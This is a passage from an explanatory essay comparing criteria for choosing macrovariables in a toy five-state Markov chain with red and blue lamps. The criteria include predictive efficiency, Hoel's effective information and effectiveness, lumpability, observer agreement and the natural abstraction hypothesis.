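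Their main example is a cubic centimetre of argon at fixed temperature, pressure and number of molecules, where only the internal energy fluctuates. The entropy of the energy is 33.3 bits. Knowing its present value leaves 4.4 bits of uncertainty about its value a millisecond later, so the predictive information is 28.9 bits and the efficiency is .87. The microstate has an entropy of about 6.6 × 10^20 bits and a predictive information of about 3.3 × 10^20 bits over one nanosecond, so its efficiency is .5.

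The two time steps differ by a factor of a million, but correcting for this would strengthen the conclusion. Over a nanosecond the efficiency of the energy would be almost 1, and over a millisecond that of the microstate would be almost zero. The exact figure of .87 is less reliable, because it depends on how finely one records the energy. One more binary digit would add about a bit to both the entropy and the remaining uncertainty, so the predictive information would stay at 28.9 bits and the efficiency would fall to about .84. Lowering it to .5 would take many more digits.

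Efficiency penalizes some artificial descriptions. Splitting state 1 of the five-state chain into two versions that behave alike would lower the full chain's efficiency to .192, because the split adds entropy but no predictive information. Shalizi and Moore avoid this drop by using the entropy of the causal states, which merge the two versions. Liu and Zhang (2026) explain in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* that such a merger never lowers efficiency, because it keeps all the predictive information and can't increase the entropy. Efficiency therefore rises whenever the entropy falls and the predictive information isn't zero.

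However, efficiency doesn't explain why totals make good macrovariables, since it can favor a single component over the total. Take 100 independent spins that each flip with probability .1 per step. A single spin has an efficiency of .53, and so does the complete list of spins, because both the predictive information and the entropy are 100 times as large. The number of up spins, which determines the magnetization, has an efficiency of only about .17, because it has an entropy of 4.4 bits but provides only about .74 bits of information about its next value.

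The entropy of the macrostate is another possible criterion, and the only one here that can select red. Shalizi and Moore show that when the macrostates are their own causal states, this entropy equals the information they contain about the microstate. The red lamp gives 1 bit and the blue lamp 0.722, so an observer limited to one lamp learns more about the present state from red. But Shalizi and Moore also treat this entropy as a measure of complexity, which a good predictor should keep low. They minimise it only among equally good predictors of the same observable, so they don't use it to compare the two lamps. A modeller who did would choose red to maximise detail or blue to minimise complexity.

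### Effective information

Predictive information depends on how often the system visits each state. Effective information is the mutual information between the system's current state and its next one when a hypothetical intervention sets the current state at random, with equal probability for every state.

The experimenter switches the blue lamp on half of the time and off half of the time. One step later, it is on with probability .6 if it was switched on and .1 if it was switched off, or .35 overall. The uncertainty about the next reading is .934 bits if the setting is unknown and .720 bits on average if it is known, so the effective information is .214 bits. The red lamp's effective information is .119 bits, the same as its predictive information, because it is already on half of the time. The full chain has .499 bits of effective information.

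Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi proposed in 2013 that the right scale for a causal model is the one with the most effective information. Hoel's *When the map is better than the territory* (2016) compares a system to a communication channel, with different causal models using different amounts of its capacity. A coarse description can have more effective information than a fine one because giving the macrostates equal probabilities need not give the microstates equal probabilities. In one of Hoel's examples, four of eight states have identical rows and lead only to one another at random, while the other four each have a single, distinct successor. This chain has 2 bits of effective information. Merging the four random states gives a deterministic five-state chain with log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits of effective information.

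In the five-state chain, though, the microstate description has by far the highest effective information. Effective information is "effectiveness", a number between 0 and 1, multiplied by log₂ n, where n is the number of states. The log₂ n factor favours descriptions with more states, and *Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) drops it. Effectiveness is high when each state has few possible successors and different states have different successors.

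The revised method first discards any coarse description whose forecasts over the next five steps are wrong from some starting state, which leaves exactly the lumpable partitions. Hoel argues that lumpability or causal closure shows only that a description is valid, and that a measure of causation is needed to show whether it adds anything. The example of the red and blue lamps needs a second criterion of this kind.

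The full chain has the highest effectiveness at .2147, but blue is less than .001 behind at .2141, and red is at .1187. If the observer reads the chain every second step, blue is clearly highest at .058, compared with .034 for the full chain and .019 for red. The same four partitions are lumpable at both intervals, so the change in ranking is due only to the time step.

Jansma and Hoel (2025), in *Engineering Emergence*, calculate the effectiveness of every partition and no longer look for a single best scale. They credit each partition with its gain in effectiveness over the most effective finer partition. The partitions with a positive gain form the system's "emergent hierarchy". One of their examples has a source state, two states that form a cycle and two sink states. Five of its 52 partitions belong to the hierarchy, and the partition into source, cycle and sink has the largest gain,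 which agrees with most people's intuition about the system.

For the lamps, the same method produces a hierarchy that contains only the microscale, because at one-step intervals none of the other 51 partitions of our five-state chain has a higher effectiveness than the singleton partition. Jansma and Hoel reject the relativist view that no level is causally privileged, but they propose a set of scales rather than a single one, and they assume that the microscale is already known.

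### Which interventions count

Critics of effective information have focused on its use of equal probabilities. The survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) defends them as the most reasonable choice for someone with no prior information. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) explains that the method uses equal probabilities twice at the macroscopic level, first to choose a macrostate and then to choose a microstate within it. For a lumpable partition, only the first choice affects the probabilities of the next macrostate.

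If an experimenter can put the five-state chain only into state 3 or state 5, they can switch the red lamp on and off but not the blue lamp, which is off in both states. This restriction is plausible because the system spends four fifths of its time in these two states. If the experimenter chooses each state with equal probability, the effective information is .119 bits for red and zero for blue.

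*Causal Geometry* (2020) treats this kind of dependence as a feature. In its example, a dimmer has more effective information than an on-off switch when the user can set it precisely, but less when the errors are large, because the middle settings then lower the effective information. The best description therefore depends partly on what the user can do.

Hoel defends equal probabilities at each scale by appealing to ordinary causal reasoning. To find out whether a light switch controls a bulb, we compare "up" with "down", and it would be absurd to weight the two positions by the number of atoms in each. Jansma and Hoel compare the procedure to running a randomized controlled trial at every scale. By this reasoning, the blue lamp's "on" setting counts as much as "off" even if an experimenter can't reach it. That is a reasonable definition of causal strength, but it doesn't determine which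 macrostates should be tested.

Their second reply is that causal emergence doesn't require the equal probabilities. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022), which Hoel co-wrote, finds it with many measures and three ways of assigning probabilities to interventions. It reports one exception, which Scott Aaronson had also raised. Overall effective information is never higher at the macroscale if each state's probability is its observed frequency, because it then equals the predictive information, which merging states can't increase.

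The five-state chain supports the defenders on this point. With observed frequencies, effectiveness at one-step intervals is .155 for the full chain and .153 for blue. At two-step intervals, it is .028 for the full chain and .040 for blue. Equal probabilities give the same order at both intervals, so in this comparison the time step matters more than the choice between these two distributions.

The scores also depend on how the microstates are listed. If we again split state 1 into two versions and give all six states the same probability, effective information rises from .499 to .505 and effectiveness falls from .215 to .195. The blue lamp, still at .214, now scores higher than the microstate, although the system's behaviour hasn't changed. Hoel's rule still works reasonably well here, because merging the two versions is also a lumpable partition and has the highest effectiveness, .215.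 But under this rule the system now has a small amount of causal emergence, where previously it had none.

Liu and Zhang report another criticism, that a search for the most effective information can pick a partition that misrepresents the dynamics. They note that later work adds an accuracy requirement. Hoel's entry requirement directly addresses this criticism. Jansma and Hoel removed that entry requirement, and say that checking for it didn't significantly alter their results.

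### The scores side by side

The table gives the scores for one-step intervals. Information and entropy are in bits.

| Criterion | Red | Blue | Full chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second eigenvalue | .4 | .5 | .5 |
| Entropy of the macrostate | 1 | .722 | 1.827 |
| Predictive information | .119 | .153 | .359 |
| Predictive efficiency | .119 | .211 | .197 |
| Effective information | .119 | .214 | .499 |
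| Effectiveness | .119 | .214 | .215 |

Blue does better than red in every row except entropy. This is some reason to prefer blue, but a weaker one than five independent wins would be, because all five measures favor a lamp whose current reading predicts its next one well. Someone who doesn't care about persistence has no reason to prefer blue based on these measures.

The criteria differ more on whether to lump the chain at all. Predictive and effective information favour the full chain, efficiency favours blue, and slowness needs a tie-break. Liu and Zhang describe in general terms how choosing the partition that maximises a stated quantity reduces the dependence on the observer, because it replaces an arbitrary point of view with a rule that several people can share. The choice still depends on the quantity and on the permitted partitions, and several partitions may tie for the maximum.

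Two modellers who agree on efficiency and a one-step interval will both choose blue, whatever they first set out to observe. If they disagree about the criterion, they can at least argue about what the model is for.

### Agreement between observers

Another approach is to look for the macrovariable that most observers would settle on. If people with different instruments and interests all arrive at the same partition, that partition is hard to dismiss as one person's choice.

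Applied to exact lumpability, this criterion selects the microstate, because 49 of the 52 possible starting partitions of the five-state chain have the singleton partition as their coarsest lumpable refinement. Counting only yes-or-no observables doesn't help, because 13 of the 15 still lead to the microstate, while one leads to red and one to blue.

Giving each starting partition one vote is a questionable prior over observers. With state 1 split into two versions, there are 203 starting partitions, and 151 of them separate the versions. All 151 lead to the six-state chain, so that chain now gets a majority of the votes, even though the distinction between the two versions has no effect on what happens next.

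Real observers may agree on a partition because they share sense organs, instruments and practical concerns. If everyone's instruments responded to the red lamp, for example, everyone would agree on the red partition. Such agreement would be useful, but it would reflect the instruments as well as the chain. Using agreement as a criterion requires an independent reason to give some observers more weight than others.

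John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis might offer a reason to prefer one lumpable partition over others. Wentworth conjectures that the information about a system that is relevant far away from it usually fits into a much smaller summary, and that a wide variety of observers will learn to use roughly the same summaries. The hypothesis is about the physical world and learning, not lumpable partitions specifically. In a chain with no spatial layout, one possible counterpart of "far away" is "far in the future".

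With this translation, observers agree much more. The present state's influence on a reading t steps ahead is a sum of terms, one for each eigenvalue below 1, and each term shrinks in proportion to the t-th power of its eigenvalue. The term for the eigenvalue .5 eventually outweighs the rest, and it depends only on whether the blue lamp is on. It is missing only if the entries of the left eigenvector (2, 2, −4, 3, −3) sum to zero in every block of the observer's partition, which happens for red and for the one-block partition. For the other 50 starting partitions, the blue lamp matters most in a sufficiently long-range forecast.

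Of the 52 observers, 49 need the full microstate for exact forecasts at every range, and 50 rely mainly on the blue lamp if they look far enough ahead. The second result doesn't depend on a careful weighting of observers, although an observer who cares only about the red lamp will never rely mainly on the blue one.

This criterion requires observers to care about the distant future and ignore small corrections. In this chain, they can predict little about the distant future, so they have little to agree about. The term for .4 shrinks by only 20% per step relative to the term for .5, so it takes ten steps to fall to about a tenth of its initial relative size. By then the blue lamp's correlation with its present reading is .001.

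A defender of the hypothesis could fairly answer that a five-state chain with eigenvalues of .5 and .4 is a poor model of the world. If the eigenvalues were .99 and .4, the observers would agree after a few steps, when nearly all of the slow information would still be available. Whether the systems people care about have such a gap between eigenvalues is an empirical question. In systems that do, observers who start with very different observables would have good reason to track the same slow variable.
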